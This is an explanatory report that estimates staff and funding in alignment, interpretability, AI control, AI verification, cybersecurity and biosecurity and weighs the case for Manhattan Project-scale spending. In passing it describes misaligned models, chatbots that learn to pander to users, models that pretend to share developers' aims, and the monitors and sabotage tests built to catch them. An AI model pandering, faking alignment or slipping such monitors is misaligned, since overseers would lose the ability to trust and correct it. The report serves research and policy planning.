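# People and money across six AI safety fields, and the case for Manhattan Project-scale funding

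## The six fields and the scale of the Manhattan Project

Six fields of research and practice aim to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI): alignment, interpretability, AI control, AI verification, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Cybersecurity and biosecurity are far older than today's AI and also protect people against many other threats. The other four are young, and their staff work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and small non-profits. Staff and budgets differ between the six by orders of magnitude. Investment in AI was on course in 2026 to exceed the yearly output of a top-30 national economy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One proposed response is to fund all six fields at once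 on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

### What each field does

Alignment is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The danger is a capable system that pursues something else, which can result even from a training signal that looks harmless. For example, a chatbot rewarded for answers that users approve of may learn to pander to their opinions. Alignment researchers produce training methods, written specifications of how a model should behave, and tests of whether it does. As Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point out, scientists still largely don't understand what goals or values, if any, current systems have, so in practice most of this work focuses on how systems behave.

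A model may give acceptable answers for bad reasons, and its outputs alone may not reveal that. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. It produces tools and experiments, such as a method for finding the internal pattern that corresponds to a concept like deception and then altering it. Some leading developers already use such tools to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor models as they run. It is still unclear whether the newer techniques work better than simpler methods.

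AI control is work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned, meaning that they have aims nobody intended. People in this field build safeguards around a model to limit what it can do and monitor what it does, and they test how well those safeguards work. One example is a separate program that checks each action proposed by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) and blocks the ones that look unsafe.

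People working on AI verification build tools that let an outside party check claims about how AI is developed or used. One example is a mechanism inside a computer chip that issues a trustworthy record of who is running what, where and on how much hardware, without exposing the owner's model or data. Two companies or states might each accept limits on AI if they could be sure the other was keeping to them, but without that assurance neither has much reason to hold back.

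Computer scientists also use the word "verification", but for proving mathematically that a piece of software has a stated property. Trager (2025), in the talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, likens this to questioning a system you control. In the other kind of verification, someone else runs the system and is trying to convince you that it has the right properties, which adds problems of trust to the technical ones. Trager also gives a reason to want outside checks even if safety research goes well. Developers trade safety against performance, so if a discovery makes systems safer at every level of performance, competing developers may use the gain to increase performance and give up much of the extra safety, unless each can confirm that its rivals are not doing so.

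Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data, and most of it would exist without language models. The most relevant part here is AI security, which protects AI models and data centres from theft and sabotage, or defends others against attacks made with AI. People in this field build secure hardware, software and monitoring systems, and fix flaws. For example, Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that helps researchers find previously unknown software flaws. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that in 2025 Big Sleep directly foiled attempts to exploit one. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws. New models have raised the number of vulnerabilities that people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and defenders need to patch each one before attackers exploit it.

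Biosecurity means preventing, detecting and limiting outbreaks of disease, including engineered ones. AI is relevant because a model that knows enough biology might help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their tests could not rule this out. Biosecurity workers produce early-warning networks, vaccines, stockpiles and rules for laboratories. They also build screening systems that help companies that make DNA to order flag dangerous genetic sequences before anyone can obtain them. Much of this would be worth having against natural disease alone, so it is hard to say how much of a biosecurity budget counts as AI safety spending.

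### How to count people and money

The usual unit for people is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person in a full-time job. Two researchers who each spend half their week on interpretability make one FTE, though in practice whoever does the counting has to guess these fractions. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of papers and posts into research agendas, with about two hours spent on each entry, and gives a range of FTEs for many of them. The range for "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, is 10 to 50. For the everyday tuning of models' behaviour at the large companies, the review gives only a figure above 500 "in some sense". It uses only public information and says that this makes its estimates wrong by an unknown factor. It also leaves out misuse, policy, high-security data centres and automated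 cybersecurity, so its total does not cover all six fields.

Careful people arrive at different headcounts partly because academics can be counted in several ways. A professor who writes one alignment paper a year and supervises five students on other subjects could count as zero, a fraction, or six, depending on whether the count is of time, authors or laboratory members. Company staff are hard to count because safety and product work overlap. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions is doing product development and, by most definitions, alignment, and the employer decides which team the job belongs to. Arb Research estimated that safety teams at five large AI companies ranged from under 5% of staff to under 1%, but those shares depend on how the companies assign such jobs.

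Some people fit more than one field. Someone who builds a monitor that reads a model's internal workings for signs of deception could be counted under interpretability, alignment or AI control. The fields' boundaries also vary between sources. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues place interpretability in their section on verification, meaning checks that a system meets its specification, and discuss chip-based compliance checks in their chapter on control. Anyone who adds up six separate counts will therefore count some workers twice and miss others whom each counter assigned to another field.

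Money comes from three places, some more visible to outsiders than others. Philanthropic grants are the most visible because many funders publish the recipient and amount, though pledged money has not yet been paid and may cover several causes. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit tied to the company behind ChatGPT, pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience. That description does not show how much will reach any one of the six fields.

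Government budgets are public too, but officials rarely divide them into these fields. Some schemes are clearly labelled, such as the UK AI Security Institute's seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in all, for projects that safeguard societal systems. But the American defence research agency DARPA also funds TRACTOR, a project to convert old computer code into a safer language. This is plainly cybersecurity, but people could disagree about whether it also counts as spending on the dangers of AI.

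Companies' internal spending is the largest unknown. Google DeepMind's explicit spending was £1.3 billion in 2024, but Arb Research note that this leaves out most of the real total, including the computing for its Gemini models. The figure also doesn't list safety spending separately. To work that out, outsiders have to estimate the number of safety staff, assume a cost per person, and guess the cost of computing, which may be higher than the cost of staff for some experiments.

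### The yardstick

The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, observed that almost every week somebody called for a new one, for causes such as cancer or solar power. In AI, the phrase has often meant nearly the opposite of a safety programme. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get*, start from a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the country fund such a project to race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work. Here, "Manhattan Project-scale" refers only to spending tens of billions of present-day dollars on one goal within a few years.

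Most of the figures in the table below come from the standard government comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The workforce numbers for the Manhattan Project come from Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project* (2013), and those for Apollo come from a NASA spokesperson quoted in *How Government Contractors Helped Send a Man to the Moon* (ClearanceJobs, 2019).

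| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Cost in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Yearly average in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of US output (GDP), peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Workforce | 125,310 at the peak, June 1944 | about 410,000 in the mid-1960s, for all of NASA and its contractors |

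The Congressional Research Service appears to be wrong in giving 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year. The monthly accounts in the official history show spending of $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. The economy was then worth a little over $200 billion a year, and only the 1944 sum comes to 0.4% of that, so the percentage still seems correct.

The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses accounts that run to the end of 1945 and total $1.89 billion. About 80% of that paid for the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, several of which used competing methods. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, took 4%. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

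The workforce was divided in a similar way. Los Alamos and its associated sites never had more than a couple of thousand people, and construction crews and plant operators made up most of the rest. Turnover among builders at the Hanford plutonium site averaged 20% a month, and the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, four times the number employed at the peak. Comparisons between a present-day field and the Manhattan Project should therefore use the same measure for both, either peak employment or the total number of people who ever worked on them.

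The Manhattan Project's cost in today's money depends on how one measures worth. Williamson and Cain's *Defining Measures of Worth* gives the example of an accountant's salary of $2,250 in 1931. In 2021 dollars, it comes to $40,000 by consumer prices, but more than $668,000 if one keeps its share of national output constant. Consumer prices suit everyday purchases such as bread. For a large capital project, Wellerstein argued in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), an index of prices across the whole economy makes more sense. For a later table, he chose an index of production workers' labour costs, because so much of the work was construction, and got about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* gives a range of $30 billion to $50 billion in present-day money.

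Those methods estimate roughly what it would cost to buy the same things again. Estimating what would be an equal effort for the country gives a figure several times larger. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4% of American output, the project's share in its peak year, was about $122 billion in 2025, for that one year alone. Hutcheson (2010), in *Has EUV development cost more than the Manhattan Project*, used the same approach for the whole cost and reached $281 billion in 2010 dollars. His figure is about twice what it should be because he treated the money as 1940 dollars, when the project had not yet begun, and the American economy more than doubled in money terms over the next four years. The definition of Manhattan Project scale as tens of billions of dollars is based on the cost of buying the same things again. Somebody who calls for a Manhattan Project and means an equal national effort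 is asking for hundreds of billions.

Apollo is the better-documented programme, but its cost is still in dispute. NASA's total is $19.4 billion, while Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts direct costs alone at $20.6 billion and a 1973 report to Congress gives $25.4 billion. These figures differ by about 30%, even though the programme is finished and was run by a single agency with public budgets. Estimates for six overlapping fields, partly inside private companies, will be rougher, so a 30% difference between two of them is not a concern. Comparison with a programme of this size can help to judge differences of ten or a hundred times. The question for each field is whether it lacks trained people, money, computing power or customers for its results, and whether sums on this scale would supply what is missing.

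## People and money in AI verification and AI control

In August 2026, Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 engineers in the world worked full-time on AI verification. Milton also estimated that there were fewer than a dozen projects, and that fewer than three had more than five full-time staff. All technical research on verification for international coordination had cost less than £15 million (about $20 million) to date, and possibly as little as £5 million.

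Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield engineering company that works on AI verification, and wrote the article to persuade the British government to fund the field. Milton admits the interest ("we're talking our own book"). A low count of existing projects helps the case for funding, because it means that almost any new project would be among the largest in the world. But somebody who runs one of a dozen projects probably knows most of the others. Milton doesn't explain the method behind the estimates, and they could easily leave out a classified government project or a small team inside a chip company.

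The figures for people and money are at least consistent. If an engineer costs £200,000 a year including equipment, which is only an assumption, 15 of them cost £3 million a year. The field presumably had fewer than 15 engineers for most of its history. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field's start to 2020, when researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published a paper calling for ways to make claims about AI development checkable. A total of £5 million to £15 million over six years is therefore believable.

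Other counts are higher. In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought about 40 people to Berkeley, California, for a two-day workshop on AI verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, has 27 authors, most of them at universities and policy institutes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper, has 12 authors from the US, Europe and China.

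Milton could still be right, because engineers and policy researchers are counting different people. Milton counted people who build hardware and software full-time. The workshop also included independent researchers and think tank staff, some of whom came in a personal capacity, and authorship of the Oxford report required only contributing some ideas or writing. A policy researcher would count a treaty lawyer who spends a month a year on the subject, since an agreement needs lawyers as well as devices, but an engineer who wants to know how many people could help build a device next year would not.

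The total also depends on which technologies are counted as part of the field. Nvidia's recent AI chips support confidential computing, which keeps data secret even from the owner of the machine that processes it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that the technology is probably good enough to start checking claims about commercial models. OpenMined, a non-profit, has run a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which each party could use the other's data without seeing it. Milton's 15 do not include the chip companies' engineers who developed confidential computing, and the £15 million does not include those companies' spending on it.

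### What the engineers are trying to build

Confidential computing probably wouldn't withstand a determined attack by the US or China, so an agreement between them would need something stronger. The goal is a system that lets one country check how another uses its AI data centres without learning the other's secrets. The country being checked is the "prover", and the country that checks is the "verifier". The rules might allow certain machines to run finished models but not train new ones, or to run only models that have passed agreed tests.

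Most participants at the Berkeley workshop agreed on the outline of a first version. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a design of this kind in detail. It works roughly as follows:

1. The prover declares its workloads, meaning the computing jobs that its machines run. One entry might state that a certain stretch of network traffic was a model's answer to a user.
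2. Devices in the data centre, called network taps, copy the data that goes in and out of a group of machines, which may contain a few hundred AI chips. The taps convert the data into hashes. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint: the same data always produce the same hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data.
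3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The prover enters those data into a secure checking facility on its own site, which is cut off from outside networks. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, so the prover can't substitute something harmless. They then run the declared job again to see whether it gives the same result.
5. Each country uses its own computers for this check. If the two sets of computers agree, a very short result goes to both sides, usually just that there was no problem. A mismatch leads to an investigation.

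The verifier needs to check only a small sample, because a country that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time. If one job in 1,000 breaks the rules and the verifier checks 5,000 jobs at random, the chance of missing every violation is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. This assumes that the checks work perfectly and that every job passes through a tap. Guards, cameras and sensors would therefore have to make sure that no machine had a hidden connection, and inspectors would have to examine the equipment periodically.

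The draft proposes devices that engineers can add to existing data centres, built from parts already on sale. Designing and making new AI chips takes years, and neither country would probably trust a chip that the other might have tampered with. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the draft design, both countries have to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as a glass fibre that splits a beam of light in two.

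Other designs differ mainly in where the checking happens and who controls the space. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides supervise. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a "Glass Perimeter", a literal glass boundary between the two parties, who can both see all the data that cross it. Its author thinks most of the remaining work is engineering with existing technologies and needs no fundamental breakthrough.

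If that is right, the field is unusually well suited to extra money, because funders could pay for known tasks rather than discoveries. Researchers who made more formal assessments were a little less confident. Harack and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres in 2025, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They expected only limited verification of AI in weapons even after that effort, mostly for political reasons. Shih and colleagues found in November 2026 that the available methods varied in maturity and still needed research, testing, and discussions with governments and industry.

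### Which skills are missing

Participants at the workshop said the field was short of talent, funding and coordinators. Its most urgent gaps are in hardware expertise. A tap has to process traffic at a data centre's full network speed and still be simple enough for a suspicious government to accept. Building one requires people who can program FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and specialists in optical components and data-centre networks. The organisers also hoped to recruit from high-frequency trading firms, which build similar high-speed hardware.

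The checking facility needs other specialists. Cryptographers design the hashes and the rules for exchanging them. Machine learning engineers have to make sure that rerunning a job gives the same answer, which is hard because different chips can round numbers differently. Security researchers then try to break the system. Few of these people have a background in AI safety, and most could presumably earn far more elsewhere, so the figure of 15 engineers may be a poor guide to how many the field could hire with good salaries.

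The shortage of people is particularly severe in mainland China, where the workshop's participants found almost nobody working on verification for treaties. This matters because a system that only American and British engineers have examined will not reassure the Chinese government. The paper by Shih and colleagues shows that some Chinese experts are now working with Western ones, though more on policy than on devices.

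The field also lacks founders and managers. Funders can't support projects that nobody has started, and with fewer than a dozen projects, new engineers have few places to work. Some funding is already available for new projects. Longview, a philanthropic organisation, has invited proposals for hardware that could support AI verification.

### What each stage would cost

There appears to be no published estimate of the cost of a first demonstration. The engineers at the workshop thought that a small one could use ordinary components and still resemble the system a treaty would need, but they had not settled which components to use, because the ones that are easiest to experiment with are less secure. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, but doesn't say what it costs. If Milton is right that the whole field had spent less than £15 million on all its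 projects by August 2026, a single demonstration presumably costs a few million pounds at most.

The next stage is a pilot that a red team, experts acting as attackers, has tried to defeat. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with Nvidia H100 servers. A government-funded red team decides how to test it and publishes the results, including the failures. The cost of this pilot isn't public either. The red team may be the hardest part to budget for. Milton thinks serious testing requires people with the skills of a national cyber agency, and a private company can't easily hire them.

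A pilot would also need time, because engineers have to run the system long enough to learn what its normal faults look like. Computers make occasional errors, so a hash that fails to match could mean cheating or a faulty part. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it ignores them, a cheat can blame the equipment. The British government ran a similar rehearsal around 1990, when it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets.

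The closest figure to a cost estimate for these early stages is £10 million. Milton, who wants the UK to build up a programme in steps, thinks a project of this size would put the country in the lead. The sum is at least two-thirds of all previous spending, and possibly double it. But it is a suggested opening commitment for a government, not a costed plan for completing a pilot.

There is no cost estimate for a deployable system, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware that the system monitors, and ideally less than 1%, on the view that governments and companies would resist paying more. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million. Nobody has shown that a real system could meet either limit. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would be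 an additional expense, and they give no price for it in their summary of the plan.

At these percentages, AI verification might need Manhattan Project-scale money if an agreement covered enough hardware. For $1 trillion of hardware, even 1% would be $10 billion. Nearly all of that would pay for making, installing and guarding equipment after governments had agreed to use it, much as most of the Manhattan Project's budget paid for industrial plants. The research to date has cost hundreds of times less. A funder could not usefully spend $10 billion on 15 engineers today, but a very small part of it could pay for several competing designs and pilots.

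### Who wants verification tools

Employees of AI companies have begun to ask for tools of this kind. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In a passage that Milton quotes, they asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. The letter later passed 1,300 signatures, more than 80 for every engineer working full-time on verification.

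The letter asks for technical and governance tools in general. Milton and Amodo take this to mean verification. That interpretation serves their interests, but it also seems reasonable, since rivals are unlikely to slow down together unless they can check on each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI developers can't simply go slower because an agreement with rival countries would be hard to enforce.

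The letter is weaker evidence that anyone would install the finished tools. Its signatories work for the companies but don't control their budgets or data centres, and only governments can make a treaty. The workshop's participants disagreed about how much a working system would change leaders' decisions. Some thought it would remove the most common excuse for racing. Others pointed out that countries currently seem to want faster AI development anyway. Milton notes that the US, or even a single American developer, could slow the pace considerably without an international agreement.

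Ordinary customers may be an easier market. A business that pays for a particular model can't easily confirm that the provider isn't running a cheaper one instead. The same methods could let it check, and a company that sold this service would be using its customers' money to develop parts of a treaty system. But commercial customers would probably accept weaker security than rival governments would, so sales to them might not fund the most difficult research.

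### How many people work on AI control

AI control is also a small field, but AI companies already use its results and it receives much larger grants. Arb Research's 2025 review estimated that the field had 5 to 50 FTEs and listed 22 publications for the year. Even that wide range may understate the uncertainty, because the review lists closely related work separately. It gives 10 to 100 FTEs for monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, and more than 100 for the filters and monitors that companies run alongside their products. If AI control includes all work on limiting and monitoring what AI systems can do, at least part of both belongs to it and the total could exceed 100 FTEs.

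The field has probably grown since then. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a summary by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists attended the field's second annual conference that April. FAR.AI hosted the conference with Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that pioneered AI control.

A conference attracts people who are curious, want a job in the field or work on something nearby, so the 200 attendees can't all be counted as working on AI control. The speakers included an assistant professor who studies the corruption of training data, the co-founder of a company that sells secure computing, and a forecaster of AI progress. Some attendees may spend only a few days a year on control. If attendees spent an average of a quarter of their working time on it, they would amount to 50 FTEs, which is within Arb Research's range. The attendance figure may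 also leave out company engineers who work on control every day but didn't attend.

*ControlConf 2026* reports that a year before the conference, only Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had dedicated control teams, though people elsewhere wrote occasional papers. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were using control systems on their own AI agents, and their staff described these systems at the conference. Anthropic and Meta had begun to publish tests for sabotage with their new models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had sent a researcher to spend three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal safeguards. Arb Research also lists Google DeepMind among the organisations that work on control.

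Control staff at these companies are hard to count because safety and product work overlap. For example, Anthropic's coding tool now has a mode in which a model decides whether each action should go ahead, so the user doesn't have to approve every one. A count of dedicated teams would probably leave out the engineers who built this mode, though their work may reach far more users than a research paper would.

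The speaker who opened the conference hypothesized that AI control may be limited mainly by how much capability AI companies are willing to give up for safety, rather than by a shortage of techniques. If so, the field needs companies willing to use its techniques more than it needs additional researchers.

### How much money AI control receives

Redwood Research has the best-documented budget. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. In an announcement the same month, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving said its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. Half of $70 million is close to $36 million, so the two figures may describe the same money, and adding them would risk counting it twice.

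Either figure is a large increase. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, once recommended $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. At $35 million a year, the new support is five times as much. Redwood's staff may not grow fivefold, because Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and to raise salaries. Redwood also studies problems other than control, such as models that pretend to share their developers' aims, so the grant is an upper limit on how much of Coefficient Giving's money it will spend on control.

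The same caution applies to FAR.AI, the conference's other host. It obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and other funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That money supports all of its research, events and training, and the announcement doesn't give a separate amount for control.

Even with these deductions, AI control is much better funded than AI verification. If Milton's estimate is right, Redwood alone stands to receive more in one year than all technical verification projects worldwide had spent by August 2026. The comparison also leaves out what AI companies themselves spend on control. There appears to be no public figure for that spending, and it may well be larger than all the grants combined.

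## People and money in alignment and interpretability

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Most of the technical FTEs work on alignment and interpretability, but the figure also includes people who test models for dangerous capabilities, some AI security staff and a few people in AI control. McAleese had earlier estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs for 2022. If both estimates are right, the technical workforce doubled in three years and the non-technical workforce grew almost fivefold.

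### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked at each. The technical list has 68 active organisations with 620 FTEs, and the non-technical list has 45 with 489. An exponential curve fitted the technical figures best, with organisations growing 24% a year since 2010 and FTEs growing 21%. At 21% a year, the number of FTEs doubles in a little over three and a half years. The non-technical figures were closer to a straight line, though they rose faster from about 2023.

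The 21% is probably too low. McAleese published one staff figure and one founding date for each organisation, so the curve appears to include every organisation at its present size from the date it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, would be counted as having 30 safety researchers when it started in 2010. This would exaggerate the size of the early field and so understate its growth since.

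Nobody seems to have published a full recount since then. Extending McAleese's curve gives nearly 800 technical FTEs for December 2026, but the real number may well be higher, because funding has grown much faster than 21% a year. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

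Readers objected that the 2025 count measured employment at AI safety organisations rather than the number of people doing safety work. One reader, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, thought many academics work on safety without using the label. This reader put the center's technical staff at 18 FTEs, compared with McAleese's 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that the count left out people such as language model researchers who spend only part of the week on safety.

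Other errors inflate the count. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge with 25 non-technical FTEs, but a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Overall, the technical figure is probably too low and the non-technical one may be too high.

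The largest uncertainty is how many company staff to count. McAleese gave a total of 90 technical FTEs at four companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Arb Research estimates that 500 or more people tune models' everyday behaviour, and adding them would nearly double McAleese's overall technical total.

### What the researchers work on

Arb Research's 2025 review gives a better idea of how the technical workforce is divided. The table shows some of its estimates and the number of publications it listed for the year.

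| Research agenda | What people do | Publications | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | | |
| Reverse engineering | Break a model into parts and work out what each part computes | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Separate a model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise | 44 | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find the internal patterns for concepts such as deception, and watch for them | 11 | 50–100 |
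| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to specific safety problems | 3 | 30–60 |
| Model diffing | Find out what further training changed inside a model | 9 | 10–30 |
| **Alignment** | | | |
| Synthetic data | Train models on AI-generated examples of good behaviour | 8 | 50–150 |
| Emergent misalignment | Study why training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can spread to others | 17 | 10–50 |
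| Heuristic explanations | Develop formal explanations of a model that could predict rare, extreme behaviour | 5 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how different minds arrive at the same concepts | 10 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means to align one with another | 6 | 3 |

Adding up the review's rows does not give a reliable total for interpretability. The ranges for its 14 interpretability agendas sum to about 380 to 930 FTEs, and the upper end is well above McAleese's total for all of technical AI safety. The organisations that McAleese classed as interpretability groups had only 122 FTEs, even though that includes everyone counted at Anthropic.

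The sum is too high because the agendas share people. The review lists Jack Lindsey of Anthropic under sparse coding, model diffing and two other agendas. Its lists for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", each with 30 to 60 FTEs, begin with the same seven names. They include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who presumably spend very little time on either agenda.

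Adding up the estimates would also leave people out, because some agendas have no estimate. Two examples are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically. The number of interpretability researchers is probably between McAleese's 122 and a few hundred.

The ranges are more useful for comparing agendas. Even with double counting, the eight theoretical agendas that have estimates total only 14 to 73 FTEs, so reverse engineering alone probably employs more people than all eight combined. One resignation is a serious loss for an agenda with three workers, and a grant that would be routine elsewhere could double the agenda's size.

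### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the best-documented public fund for alignment. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. New partners later added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the total to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty projects won grants, about one in 13 applications.

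Grants averaged £450,000 a project and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Many went to people outside AI safety organisations. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, including what it should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli will test an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and check whether this makes it easier to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

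OpenAI had no say in which projects its money supported. It explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already approved. It also said that its own staff are best placed to do research that needs its newest models and a lot of computing, but that outsiders are worth funding because today's main methods may stop working as AI advances, and independent researchers are more likely to have explored something different.

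The £27 million is not a yearly budget. When the institute announced the grants, it planned to open another round that summer. In a later notice, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. An economist who used one of these grants to move into alignment may therefore need a different funder to stay in the field.

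### The Resolution grant

One new organisation has since received more than four times as much as all 60 projects combined. Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its $160 million grant was announced the following month, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant comes from Coefficient Giving, which calls it the largest it has ever made for AI safety. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation.

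Only $108 million of the $160 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. This protects the funder if Resolution can't find enough good researchers, which could happen in a field this small. The announcement doesn't give the grant's length, so its annual value is unknown.

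Resolution aims to find methods that would justify much higher confidence that an AI system is aligned, or evidence of why this is hard. It plans to spend the money on a large group of researchers and on computing. It plans to use the computing for small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs, and to run AI models that help with theoretical work such as mathematical reasoning. A small part of the base grant will go to researchers elsewhere and to services the whole field uses.

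Resolution's case for doing this now is that AI models have recently become good enough to make real progress on theory. It also argues that theorists have more ways to find out whether they are right than experimenters who try to raise a score. A proof is either valid or not, whereas a model can score well on a safety test for the wrong reasons. But a valid proof can rest on assumptions that don't hold for real AI systems, which is presumably one reason Resolution is hiring experimenters too.

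The grant is very large relative to the number of researchers available. Assuming a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, $108 million would pay for 72 people for three years. That is about the upper end of Arb Research's headcount estimates for the eight theoretical agendas combined. Resolution will therefore have to recruit from outside alignment, take staff from existing groups, or spend much of the money on computing.

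Funders are also trying to bring in new people. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It decided 12 days after the first conversation, while Resolution's much larger grant took six weeks.

### What AI companies disclose

Companies reveal far less about their own alignment work. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety research and devotes much of its alignment effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models. It does not give staff numbers, a budget or the amount of computing used. It gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, but that figure does not show how much it spends internally.

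Arb Research listed 21 safety publications from Anthropic in 2025, 14 from Google DeepMind, 12 from OpenAI, 6 from Meta and none from xAI. Publication counts are a poor guide to headcount, because a company can keep its most useful results private and one paper may take ten times as much work as another. Still, they suggest that McAleese's figure of 15 FTEs for OpenAI is low, unless its staff were unusually productive.

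The missing computing figures matter at least as much as the missing headcounts, because some experiments cost more in computing than in salaries. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether $160 million makes Resolution a serious rival to the companies' internal teams or a small addition to them. Resolution claims only to bring rigorous research closer to an equal footing with the leading companies.

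### Whether interpretability took too many people

Interpretability has grown so quickly that some safety researchers think it took people from more useful work. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain a model's internal computations in detail. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says it went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda helped found the branch, but now thinks its most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, probably can't be achieved.

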